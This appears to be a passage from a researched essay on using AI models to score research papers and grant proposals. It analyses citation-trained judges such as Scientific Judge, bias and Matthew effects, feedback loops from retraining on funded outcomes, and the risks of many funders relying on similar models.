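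The models preferred papers about core methods and theory to papers about applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was near the top of the shared map, and a paper on 3D object detection was near the bottom. A crude index, which counted words such as "teacher" and "distill" and subtracted words such as "video" and "medical", had a correlation of 0.54 with the shared map. Relevance may explain some of this preference, because the assigned topic was knowledge distillation or model compression in general, and a paper about the core technique arguably fits that better than one about a particular use.

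Alemohammad and colleagues report no comparison between the map and the papers' real citation counts. Their sample would also make a link harder to detect, since it leaves out papers with fewer than 50 or more than 500 citations. Even a clear correlation would fit both explanations, because scientists may cite the same kinds of papers that the models favour.

When other models paraphrased the titles and abstracts, changing nearly all the wording but keeping the meaning, GPT-5 mini's map stayed almost the same (a correlation of at least 0.96), so it was not matching memorised phrases. But a model may still recognise a paper from its ideas, just as GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote some anonymous papers.

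The best clue comes from the model-written papers, which had no reputation for a model to learn. Each model still consistently favoured some of them, so text alone can produce some concentration. But the models agreed much less about which papers they preferred, with the correlation between their preferences falling from 0.68 for real papers to 0.20 for model-written ones. This suggests that their agreement depends partly on what they have learned about the real literature. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model-written papers were all reviews and position pieces on one topic, and may have differed too little for the models to agree on which were best.

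Real papers published after the models' training ended would make a better test. If the models' scores agreed just as strongly on those, the models could not be relying on the papers' citation records. They might still have learned to favour the kinds of papers scientists cited in the past, which would be harder to rule out.

### From references to grants

Choosing references is a different task from scoring grants. A review may cite a mediocre paper because it supports a particular point. A proposal also has no citations for a model to have learned about, though the model may know the applicant's earlier papers or which topics are popular. The experiment covered only one topic in computer science, so the preference for core methods over applications may not appear elsewhere.

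Funders do face a limit much like the one on citations. The models' preferences only became visible when the models had to leave out most papers, and a funder that supports one proposal in ten has to be far more selective than a model that can cite ten papers in thirty. A slight but consistent preference could then decide who gets the money. That preference would matter even more if many funders relied on similar models, because an applicant rejected by one could expect to be rejected by the others.

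The closest evidence from real proposals is less worrying. Sandström and Thelwall tested six small models on Swedish fellowship applications, and the models agreed with one another about half as closely as those in the citation experiment. They also agreed less closely than the two expert panels did, although the panels could see the applicants' records. This limited evidence suggests that AI scorers would not make grant decisions more uniform than experts already do, but newer models may agree more.

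As in the citation experiment, combining models made little difference. The six models' average scores seemed slightly closer to the experts' scores, but the gain was small enough to be chance. A funder shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as independent evidence, even if the models come from different companies and neither was given the applicant's name. The funder could measure the overlap by running several models on the blinded proposals from a past competition, having each select as many winners as there were grants, and comparing their lists with each other and with random ones.

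## What does a model learn when citations are its training labels?

The models that chose references may have absorbed past citations from their training text without anyone intending it. Some developers deliberately train models on citations to produce a **citation-trained judge**, an AI scorer whose training labels record which papers received more citations. These labels are easy to collect, exist for millions of papers, and reflect the choices of a whole field over several years, whereas a panel's scores come from a few people in a few weeks. But papers gain citations for several reasons, and a model trained to predict the total can't learn from it which of those reasons matter to a funder.

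### What goes into a citation count

It helps to split a paper's citation count, *C*, into four parts:

log(*C* + 1) = quality + visibility + topic popularity + noise

Visibility is the attention a paper gets because of its authors, institution or journal, regardless of its content. Noise is luck, which averages out to zero. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a famous name that raises any paper's citations by a third adds roughly the same amount to the logarithm of each paper's count.

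A model that sees only the text and minimizes its squared error predicts the average of this sum among papers with that text. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the noise drops out and the best prediction is the expected quality plus the expected visibility plus the expected topic popularity, each given the text. Removing the authors' names doesn't remove the visibility term, because the text can still contain clues to their status.

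A model trained to predict citations can learn mostly the parts of a citation count that are easiest to read from the text, and little about quality. Suppose the four parts are independent and have equal variance, and an abstract reveals topic popularity completely but only a fifth of the variance in quality and a fifth of the variance in visibility. The best prediction from abstracts would then have a correlation of 0.59 with citations, which would look like a success, but only 0.17 with quality. Citation counts themselves would have a correlation of 0.50 with quality, and a model trained on the same abstracts with true quality as its label would reach 0.45. The model trained on citations is a worse guide to quality than its own labels because topic popularity makes up five sevenths of the variance in its scores.

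Nobody knows how much of a paper's citation count reflects its quality and how much reflects other factors. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that citation metrics capture visibility, prestige and network effects more than quality. That seems too strong if the only factor considered is the author's name. Azoulay and colleagues found that when scientists received a major honour, most of their existing papers gained hardly any citations from it, although the comparison included only scientists who were already successful.

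Rewarding a popular topic helps unknown authors who work on it as much as famous ones, so it is not in itself a Matthew effect. It could still concentrate money on subjects that many people already study.

### How choosing amplifies a small advantage

Suppose two papers are equally good, but one comes from a better-placed group, and such papers receive more citations than their equals 60 per cent of the time. If the judge can tell which paper that is and nothing else separates the two, it is most accurate when it always picks that paper, which makes it right 60 per cent of the time. If it picked that paper only 60 per cent of the time, it would be right in just 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. Training for accuracy therefore teaches the judge to pick the better-placed group's paper every time, even though its advantage in citations is modest.

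Real papers also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. Suppose each pair contains one paper from a better-placed group and one from another group that is equally good on average, and the better-placed paper gets more citations in 60 per cent of pairs. Assume also that everything else affecting the difference in citations, including quality, topic and luck, follows a normal distribution, and that the judge can detect some of it from the text.

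| Share of the other variation that the judge can read | How often it picks the better-placed paper |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Half | 64% |
| A quarter | 69% |
| A tenth | 79% |
| None | 100% |

The less a judge can learn from the text, the more it relies on the group's standing. This is a particular concern for grant proposals, which have no results to read.

A judge that reported a 60 per cent chance instead of choosing a proposal would not exaggerate anything. But a funder that then gave the grant to the proposal with the higher chance would bring the exaggeration back. The same applies to scorers trained on past funding decisions, if those decisions favoured some applicants over equally good ones.

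### Predictors that use authors and journals

Researchers have tried to predict citations for well over a decade. Early systems used hand-picked features of a paper's content, authors and journal, according to the review in *MIRAI* (2026).

The best-known attempt to offer such a system to funders is DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021). It was trained on a network of papers published in 42 biotechnology-related journals between 1980 and 2019 to predict how central a paper becomes in that network, adjusted for age. Weis and Jacobson counted the top 5 per cent of papers as high-impact, and these accounted for more than 35 per cent of the total impact.

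DELPHI was meant to weaken the Matthew effect. MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* describes existing funding as biased towards top journals and a small number of groups, and presents DELPHI as a way to find "hidden gem" research. In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies, and its developers proposed using it to help build funding portfolios. Nature's *Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact* (2021) called the tool controversial.

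Weis told MIT News that the system works by "learning patterns from the history of science" and tracking the early spread of ideas. An important paper that stayed overlooked appears unimportant in that history. The field eventually noticed all 20 technologies in the test, so finding 19 of them is little evidence that the system can find work that the field overlooked. If an author's fame speeds up a paper's early spread, the system would also treat that fame as a sign of promise.

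A test on 20 computer science papers gives some idea of how much citation predictors rely on authors and journals. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) combined an LLM's analysis of each paper with a network of its references, authors, institutions and journal, then altered one piece of information at a time. Altering the journal or conference changed the predicted citations most, while altering the authors had a much smaller effect. The sample is small, and a selective journal may be a sign of quality as well as a source of visibility.

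When Cao and colleagues retrained the system without the network, its average error rose by only 6.6 per cent on papers from the same years as the training data. This may be because the authors and journal add little to a prediction, or because the text already reveals much of what they would add. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) uses a training method meant to stop its predictor from relying too heavily on patterns found in high-prestige settings.

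### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues trained the model Scientific Judge on pairs of papers for *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Its input never includes the authors or journals, and training rewards it only for picking the more-cited paper. This pushes it towards accuracy in just the way the 60 per cent example describes.

The instructions also ask which paper "has a higher citation count", not which is better. Tong and colleagues call the skill scientific taste. They define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure that impact in citations. Measuring impact this way makes it easier to show that AI can learn taste, but it ignores the difference between citations and quality.

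On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. These pairs were easier than most, because one paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The test presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the more-cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leading general-purpose models therefore seem able to recognise which kinds of papers attract citations without this training, although they may not use this ability when asked about quality.

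The judge did equally well on new papers, scoring 83.1 per cent on 904 pairs from 2025. It also scored 81.4 per cent on 194 pairs of papers published after its base model's release, so it can't simply have memorised their citation counts. But the same topics and laboratories tend to stay prominent from one year to the next, so a judge that had learned what was popular in 2024 would also do well on papers from 2025.

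Some of what the model learned seems specific to each field. Training on all fields raised the larger model's accuracy in physics by 16.8 percentage points, whereas training on computer science alone raised it by 6.5. The model may have learned which topics physicists like, or what good physics looks like. The computer science data were also only about a tenth of the full set, 83 per cent of which was physics.

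The written reasoning in one published example is mostly about popularity. The judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, and its reasons included "citation momentum" and the expectation that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant for longer. Eleven other models showed a similar preference for core methods when they chose references. However, a model's written reasons are not always what determined its choice, and a human expert might have made the same argument.

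### The reply on bias

Tong and colleagues tested whether author, institution or topic could explain the judge's success. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same narrow field and the same three months. In another 245 pairs, the two texts covered closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the test and model size.

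This is good evidence that the judge learned more than a list of prestigious groups. Some of the gain may come from more consistent answers, because the scoring counts a model as wrong if it picks a different paper when their order is swapped. This clearly matters for the weakest models. One small model scored 5.3 per cent on the main test before training, far below random guessing, which suggests that it usually chose by position.

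The test with matched authors can't show whether the judge favours prestigious authors. Suppose its score is the sum of a part that depends on the work and a bonus for the authors' standing. When both papers have the same author, the bonus cancels out, so the judge makes the same choices, with the same accuracy, however large the bonus is. But a funder mostly compares proposals from different people, where the bonus does not cancel.

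The matching is also less exact than it sounds, since a professor may write one paper with a student and the next with a famous company's laboratory. Matching by topic does not account for differences in the authors' standing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias in citations.

A more direct test would pair papers that experts had rated equally good without seeing the names, one by a well-placed author and one by a lesser-known author. If the judge picked the well-placed author's paper much more than half the time, it would have learned to recognise status from the text.

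### Reviews and online attention

The judge also got better at predicting review scores and online attention, which it had not trained on. It picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5 per cent of 611 pairs from the machine learning conference ICLR, up from 76.8 per cent before training. It picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3 per cent of 599 pairs, up from 78.1 per cent. The measure of attention came from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in news, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs.

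Tong and colleagues present this as a sign that the judgement generalises. For online attention, the evidence is ambiguous, because they also point out that Altmetric's score doesn't measure scientific quality. Good papers may attract both citations and attention, but so may papers on fashionable topics or from laboratories with press offices. According to the decomposition, a judge that had learned about topic popularity and visibility would transfer to online attention even if it had learned nothing about quality. Pairs of papers that experts rate as equally good, but that differ greatly in attention, would help to distinguish a judge of quality from a judge of popularity and visibility. A judge of quality alone should do no better than chance at predicting which paper in each pair got more attention.

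The judge's transfer to ICLR's reviews is better evidence that it learned something about quality, because the reviewers read whole papers and the conference hides authors' names. But the comparison used only the top and bottom tenths of papers by rating each year, and half the pairs differed by at least 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result suggests the judge can tell an excellent paper from a very poor one.

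Scientific Judge did much worse on closer comparisons. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned papers into anonymous research plans, each with a question, motivation, methods and planned experiments but no results, and tested Scientific Judge and 22 other existing evaluators on them.

| What decided the better idea | Scientific Judge | Best of the 23 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60.6% | 60.6% |
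| Conference reviews | 51.6% | 62.8% |
| Experts comparing a human idea with an LLM's | 20% | 81% |
| Experts comparing two LLMs' ideas | 52% | 91% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every row. Scientific Judge was the best existing evaluator at predicting citations, but it was no better than chance at predicting reviews. In the review comparisons, the accepted paper's average score was at least half a point higher than the rejected one's. The research plans still contained useful information, because when people judged 200 sets of them, their top choice matched the paper's outcome 84.5 per cent of the time.

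The format may have put Scientific Judge at a disadvantage because it was trained on abstracts of finished papers. But grant proposals look more like these plans than like abstracts, and funders have the most trouble with applicants in the middle of the ranking. Xin and colleagues conclude that training on a single signal doesn't produce judgement that transfers reliably. Their model, which also learned from reviews and synthetic examples, did better on both reviews and citations.

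The 20 per cent in the third row comes from only 50 pairs, but it is too low to be chance. The judge probably preferred ideas written by LLMs, a bias that Xin and colleagues found in general-purpose reward models. If so, the judge would favour applicants who let an LLM write their proposals.

Supporters of citation labels can reply that reviewers make mistakes too. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,365 papers on AI that reviewers had rejected but that were later published. Among the 1,000 most cited, reviewers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with eventual citations, compared with 0.78 for a system they had trained to match citations. This shows that the training worked, but the comparison with reviewers is unfair because the system was both trained and tested on citations.

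### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. They started with 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each paper, the Thinker wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. A smaller version of Scientific Judge compared every idea with the other seven and picked the one it expected to receive more citations. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so the Thinker learned to write ideas that the judge preferred.

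Both steps favour work that is already popular. The Thinker starts from highly cited papers, and the judge rewards follow-ups that resemble such papers. Ideas that would have grown out of an overlooked paper are never considered. This may suit someone extending a successful line of research, but it is a poor way to find neglected ones.

To test the Thinker, Tong and colleagues had three leading LLMs decide by majority vote which of two ideas would get more citations. The larger Thinker beat its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. When the judge used during training was itself an untrained model, the Thinker still won 73.0 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a model's judgements, and the citation labels added less.

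Nobody carried out the ideas, so there is no evidence yet that they lead to better research, or even to more citations. The three LLMs together were right on 84.4 per cent of the pairs in the citation benchmark, which Tong and colleagues take as a reason to trust them. But different models share preferences about papers, and the Thinker may have learned to match those preferences.

### Other measures of impact

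If citations are too narrow a label, developers could add other signs of success. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 215,928 pairs across 19 fields for *SCIIMPACT*, using seven measures: citations, awards, references in patents, media attention, and the popularity of code, datasets and AI models. A four-billion-parameter model improved on all seven after training. Its accuracy rose from 63.0 to 69.9 per cent for citations, from 58.7 to 72.0 per cent for media attention, and from 54.9 to 64.0 per cent for patents. These figures are not comparable with Scientific Judge's because the pairs and scoring rules differ.

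A model trained on all seven measures averaged 68.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.2 per cent for separate models trained on one measure each. Zhu and colleagues infer that the measures complement each other, although the combined model also saw many more examples. Even if the measures do complement each other, averaging them removes only the errors they don't share. A famous laboratory may get more citations, press coverage and downloads for the same work, and then all three labels contain the same visibility bonus.

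The Nobel Prize pairs avoid part of this problem because each pair compares a prize-winning paper with another paper by the same laureate. The two trained models averaged 89.8 per cent on these pairs, so they did not need differences in author fame to find the winner. They may still have recognised the winning papers, because prize-winning work is widely discussed in the text LLMs learn from. Zhu and colleagues argue that training would have helped little if memory were the main explanation, but training can also teach a model to make better use of what it remembers.

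They also warn against using such predictions for funding. Researchers might change their topics or writing to get better scores from the model, and awards and media attention may already favour certain institutions.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste partly by visibility. It scores 300 papers in six fields on a single index. Citations make up 29.5 per cent of the index, the journal's standing 15.3 per cent, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1 per cent, which together is more than half. Measures of novelty, disruptiveness, conceptual innovation and breadth make up the rest.

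The index weights each measure according to how well it predicted citations and journal standing in 998 quantum physics papers. Novelty therefore counts only to the extent that it helped predict conventional success in one specialty. Gao and colleagues apply the same weights to medicine and finance, but acknowledge that they have not tested whether the weights carry over.

One of the example papers, on cooling trapped atoms, gets 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness but only 14 for its team, and 46 overall. If its team score were 100 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise to 55, above the benchmark's average of 53.

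In one version of the test, models could look up a paper's citations, journal, and authors' affiliations before scoring it, which brought several models' scores much closer to the index. But their scores for novelty, disruptiveness, and conceptual innovation had almost no correlation with the benchmark's measures of those qualities, with or without this information. The models that improved had probably become better at converting a paper's reputation into a score.

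## What happens when the scores decide who gets to produce the next data?

A scorer trained on citations needs retraining on newer ones from time to time. If a funder has been using its scores, those scores have helped decide which projects were carried out and could be cited. This can distort the new data in two ways. A grant may bring its winner more citations, so a prediction of success may come true partly because the funder acted on it. And most rejected proposals produce no results, so the new data can't show which of them the scorer rated too low.

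### Rejected proposals leave no results

Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are known only for the people who were selected. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if their interviews were below average. If interview performance is at all related to ability, the women he hires will tend to do worse than the men. A model trained on the firm's staff would learn to rate women lower, and the firm would have no data on the better candidates he turned away.

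The error can also favour unknown applicants. If a panel demands better proposals from them than from famous applicants, the unknown applicants it funds will be better on average. A model trained on the quality of funded applicants' results would then learn to score unknown applicants higher.

Once a scorer makes the decisions itself, a small initial error can become permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an extreme example that works just as well for grants. Suppose that nine tenths of proposals are on new topics and one tenth on established ones, and that all of them would succeed. The scorer has one adjustable number, the weight it gives to established topics, from zero to some maximum. Training on results from every proposal would set the weight to zero, and the funder would support them all. But if the first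 version has any positive weight, proposals on new topics fall below the funding cutoff. Every funded project succeeds, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum.

The scorer's record looks perfect throughout. In this example, winning a grant has no effect on anyone's success, so the missing results cause the whole error. A more flexible model might do less badly, but it would still have no data on new topics to correct it.

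Missing outcomes after rejection are a bigger problem for grant proposals than for papers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only after acceptance. Researchers can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, and its citations then show whether the rejection was a mistake, but a rejected project may never be carried out, which would leave no outcome to check the decision against.

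### Predictions that make themselves true

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They also give a simple model of a biased coin, which can describe grants. Suppose that without influence from scores, projects from established groups would succeed 60 per cent of the time and those from newer groups 40 per cent. Established groups then have an advantage of 10 points, measured from the midpoint. Suppose also that high scores bring money, so each point of predicted advantage adds 0.3 points to the real one. A model trained on the original data predicts an advantage of 10 points, and the real advantage becomes 13. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 13, then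 13.9, until it settles at about 14.3.

At that point, the predictions match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. An accuracy check would show no problem, even though the scorer created 30 per cent of the advantage it predicts. Choosing the model with the smallest average squared error after deployment would make this worse. That model predicts an advantage of 25 points when the real advantage after deployment is 17.5, but the wider gap makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

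The process settles because each predicted point creates less than one real point. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the data respond more strongly, retraining may never converge.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) combined both problems in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crime recorded in each so far. The officer can only record crime in the area they visit. If the areas have equal crime rates, this is a slowed-down Pólya urn, so the records settle on an arbitrary split. If the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second.

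Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can't remove the loop entirely, but they can help a great deal. If reports and patrols have equal weight in the example above, the paper's formula gives the second area, which has 52.4 per cent of the crime, 53.6 per cent of the visits.

For a funder, the equivalent of these reports is research it didn't fund. A scorer trained on the whole literature should therefore be safer than one trained only on the funder's own projects.

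Ensign and colleagues also found a correction, which is to discard some of the records from an area in proportion to how often the officer goes there. This works only if the officer sometimes visits both areas. A funder that never supports proposals below a certain score has no results from them, so it can't apply this correction.

### Two equally good groups

A small model shows when the loop makes a gap grow. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Two equally good groups hold shares *s* and 1 − *s* of past citations, and the first group's share of the funding is

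*f* = *s*ᵍ / (*s*ᵍ + (1 − *s*)ᵍ)

Here *g* is how sharply the funder favours high scores. If *g* is 1, money follows citations in proportion. If *g* is 2, a group with 60 per cent of the citations gets 69 per cent of the money. The group's next share of citations is

(1 − *L*)/2 + *L*·*f*

where *L* is how far citations depend on funding. The rest of the citations split evenly, since the groups are equally good. The table shows the first group's share when *L* is 0.8.

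| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 2 | 0.60 | 0.654 | 0.725 | 0.799 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| *g* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.541 | 0.50 |

When the groups are nearly equal, funding multiplies a small lead by *g* and the next citations multiply it by *L*, so the gap grows only if *L*·*g* exceeds 1. In the first row the product is 1.6, and even a group that started with 51 per cent would reach 60 per cent after five rounds. If the product is below 1, a gap of any size shrinks.

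A citation-trained judge could plausibly reach a *g* of 2. In the earlier example of paired papers, one judge picked the better-placed group's paper 69 per cent of the time, although that paper was cited more only 60 per cent of the time. Status bias alone would probably be too weak to produce a *g* of 2. GPT-4o-mini's bonus of 0.08 standard deviations for prestigious universities corresponds to a *g* of only about 0.4, if those universities start with 60 per cent of the citations and the funder supports the top 5 per cent of proposals. *g* is also higher when funders are more selective. If scores are normally distributed and the gap between the groups is small, a scorer that gives a *g* of 1 when half of all proposals win would give about 2.6 when only 5 per cent do.

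*L* may be much lower than 0.8. In the Dutch and British studies, grant winners overall gained no more citations than comparable losers. If *L* were 0.2, *g* would have to exceed 5 for the gap to grow. But those studies measured the effect of a single grant, and years without any funding could have a larger effect. *L* could also be close to 1 if a scorer were trained on funding decisions instead of citations, because the funder's choices would then be the labels. The "la Caixa" Foundation plans to do this in part, by counting proposals removed by its screen as examples of bad ones.

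Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that each outcome has a stable part, such as the quality of the work, and a part that depends on the previous score. If training penalises large scores, repeated retraining converges on scores proportional to the stable part, however strongly scores affect later outcomes. For example, when each point of score adds 1.6 points to the next outcome, ordinary retraining makes an initial error grow by 60 per cent a round. With the penalty Hardt suggests, the error would instead shrink by 62 per cent a round.

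The penalty may not help a funder that supports only the highest-ranked proposals. It shrinks scores, which reduces their influence in Hardt's model, but shrinking every score equally leaves the ranking and the winners unchanged. The result also requires every kind of proposal to keep producing outcomes. The stable part is anything the scorer didn't cause, which could include the fame that some applicants already had.

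### Simulated scientists

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole cycle, with the open language model Qwen3-32B acting as researchers, reviewers and funding panels. Each year, the researchers choose a topic and submit a real computer science paper as their own. Three reviewers score it, and conferences usually accept the top 30 per cent. Panels then rank grant applicants by their proposals and track records, and fund the top 23 or 10 per cent, depending on the programme. A year of research costs 10 units, a grant brings in 20, and researchers who run out of units leave.

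In three ten-year runs with 5,000 researchers each, funding became much more unequal. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. About half the researchers left. Inequality in citations hardly changed, and researchers were still working on all 53 available topics at the end.

Jin and colleagues also compared narrow winners with narrow losers in three smaller simulated worlds. Over the next three years, the winners received 1.5 units less than the losers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14.5 less to 11.5 more. The result doesn't rule out an advantage for the winners worth about half a grant.

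Luck alone can make funding unequal, without any cumulative advantage. If every researcher had a one-in-five chance of winning a grant each year, regardless of their record, the Gini coefficient of grants won would be about 0.35 after ten years. The simulated researchers also followed different strategies, and those who moved into distant topics won less funding.

The simulation left out several things that could drive a feedback loop. All the applicants near the funding line applied again, whereas many narrow losers in the Netherlands did not. The papers already existed, so a grant could keep a researcher active but couldn't improve the work. Qwen was never retrained on the results, so the simulation could test whether track records compound but not whether a scorer's mistakes compound through retraining.

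An earlier simulation suggests that the choice of which papers to show a model matters more than whether it can see citation counts. In *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025) had three older models write papers that were added to a growing literature. A search engine found relevant papers and showed the models the 20 most cited, so each citation made a paper more likely to be shown again. The repeated citation rounds run by Alemohammad and colleagues lacked this feedback. Showing the models 20 random papers from 100 relevant ones weakened the rich-get-richer pattern more than hiding all the citation counts did. Ji and colleagues ran each version only three times, but the result suggests that a screening step that decides what reviewers see could matter even if the reviewers are fair.

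Applicants can also strengthen a loop by writing for the scorer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful reading and superficial signs of quality. Work designed for acceptance takes less effort to produce, so reviewers have more to read and rely more on superficial signs, which rewards such work. The same rules can sustain either good or bad habits, because nobody gains by changing alone. The numbers in the model are illustrative, so it can't predict which outcome is more likely.

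Some evidence suggests that AI scorers would reward different proposals from those human reviewers would. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers scored papers written by LLMs higher than papers written by people. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human annotators made 30 judgements, choosing the human paper in 57 per cent and the LLM's in 33 per cent. With so few judgements, the difference could be chance.

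### When many funders use similar models

An applicant whom one funder underrates can try another, but this helps less if both use similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing a model can make the overall choices worse even when the model is more accurate than each organisation's own judgement.

Their proof is about employers, but a small example with funders shows why it happens. Two funders have one grant each, and there are three proposals, one excellent and two worthless. Each funder's own reviewers rank the excellent proposal first half the time, independently of the other funder's reviewers. A shared model ranks it first 60 per cent of the time. When the reviewers or the model don't rank it first, it is equally likely to be second or last. The funders choose in random order, and the second takes the highest remaining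 proposal on its list.

The excellent proposal gets funded 81 per cent of the time if each funder uses its own reviewers and 80 per cent if both use the model. If the model ranks it last, both funders miss it, whereas a second panel might have chosen it after the first missed it. Yet each funder is more likely to get the excellent proposal if it uses the model, whatever the other does.

The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

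Individual applicants could lose much more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20 per cent got none. The models may have been right to reject some of them. But Kim and colleagues also found that different models often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more errors in common.

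Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. About as many people get hired, and those with several offers can choose the job they like best. The argument depends on each person taking only one job, whereas a scientist can hold several grants. If five funders each fund a tenth of the same pool of applicants, 41 per cent of applicants get at least one grant when the funders choose independently. If they all choose the same people, 10 per cent get five grants each and the rest get nothing. Funders that use similar models can therefore concentrate money even if none of them becomes more selective.

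The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same company's screening software. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, which is more than expected by chance. People would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the decisions were independent.

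Several companies often used the same model, and the software reused each applicant's results for almost a year. Funders with different criteria might agree less. Bommasani and colleagues also found that every applicant would have passed at least one model if they had applied for every position.

Human bias can be easier to escape than AI bias because it varies more. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a study in which employers were slightly less likely on average to call back Black applicants, but differed greatly from one another. Human reviewers of research seem to vary more too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers with human reviews and found that the AI reviewers' perspectives were less diverse.

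### Has anyone observed the loop?

Nobody has yet observed this loop in real funding data. The Dutch grants show that an early win can lead to later ones, but people made those decisions and no scorer was trained on them. Little research exists even on a single round of automated screening, according to *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which tested it on 959 proposals to a national programme.

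Sandström and Thelwall describe "la Caixa" as apparently the first funder to use AI for reviewing. It began screening proposals with AI in 2023, so the first three-year projects to pass the screen are only now finishing. Papers from those projects will take several more years to gather citations, and even then the foundation will not know what the proposals it screened out would have produced.

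## Can a scorer trained on citation history be made to weaken the pattern?

A scorer trained on citation history could weaken the Matthew effect, but so far the case for this rests on theory and on experience in hiring. The scorer would only have to be less biased than the panels it advises or replaces, not free of bias.

### Learning from inconsistent judges

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions may not repeat the bias if the people who made those decisions were inconsistent enough.

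His model is about recruiters, but it also applies to grants. Suppose a panel repeatedly chooses between a proposal from a well-known group and one from an unknown group. The unknown group's projects would succeed 60 per cent of the time and the well-known group's 30 per cent, but the panel is biased and picks the unknown group only 40 per cent of the time. The records show a success only when the panel funded a project and the project succeeded. The unknown group therefore has a recorded success in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent of the contests, and the well-known group in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent. A model trained on these records will pick the unknown group every time.

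If the panel picks the unknown group only 25 per cent of the time, the figures become 15 per cent for the unknown group and 22.5 per cent for the well-known one. The model then always picks the well-known group, which is worse than the panel, because the panel sometimes made the better choice. With these success rates, the model helps only if the panel picks the unknown group more than a third of the time. The model needs enough of these departures from the panel's usual preference to learn from.

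Research reviewers disagree a lot, but this is less useful if they all mark down unknown applicants by the same amount and disagree only about other things. Cowgill likewise warns that some biases may be too consistent for a model to unlearn.

He tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on its past hiring, and in the experiment the algorithm randomly overruled the human screeners on whom to interview. Candidates whom only the algorithm had picked were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both had picked. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many had no referral or came from less prestigious colleges. The largest gains came from the kinds of candidates whom screeners had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently.

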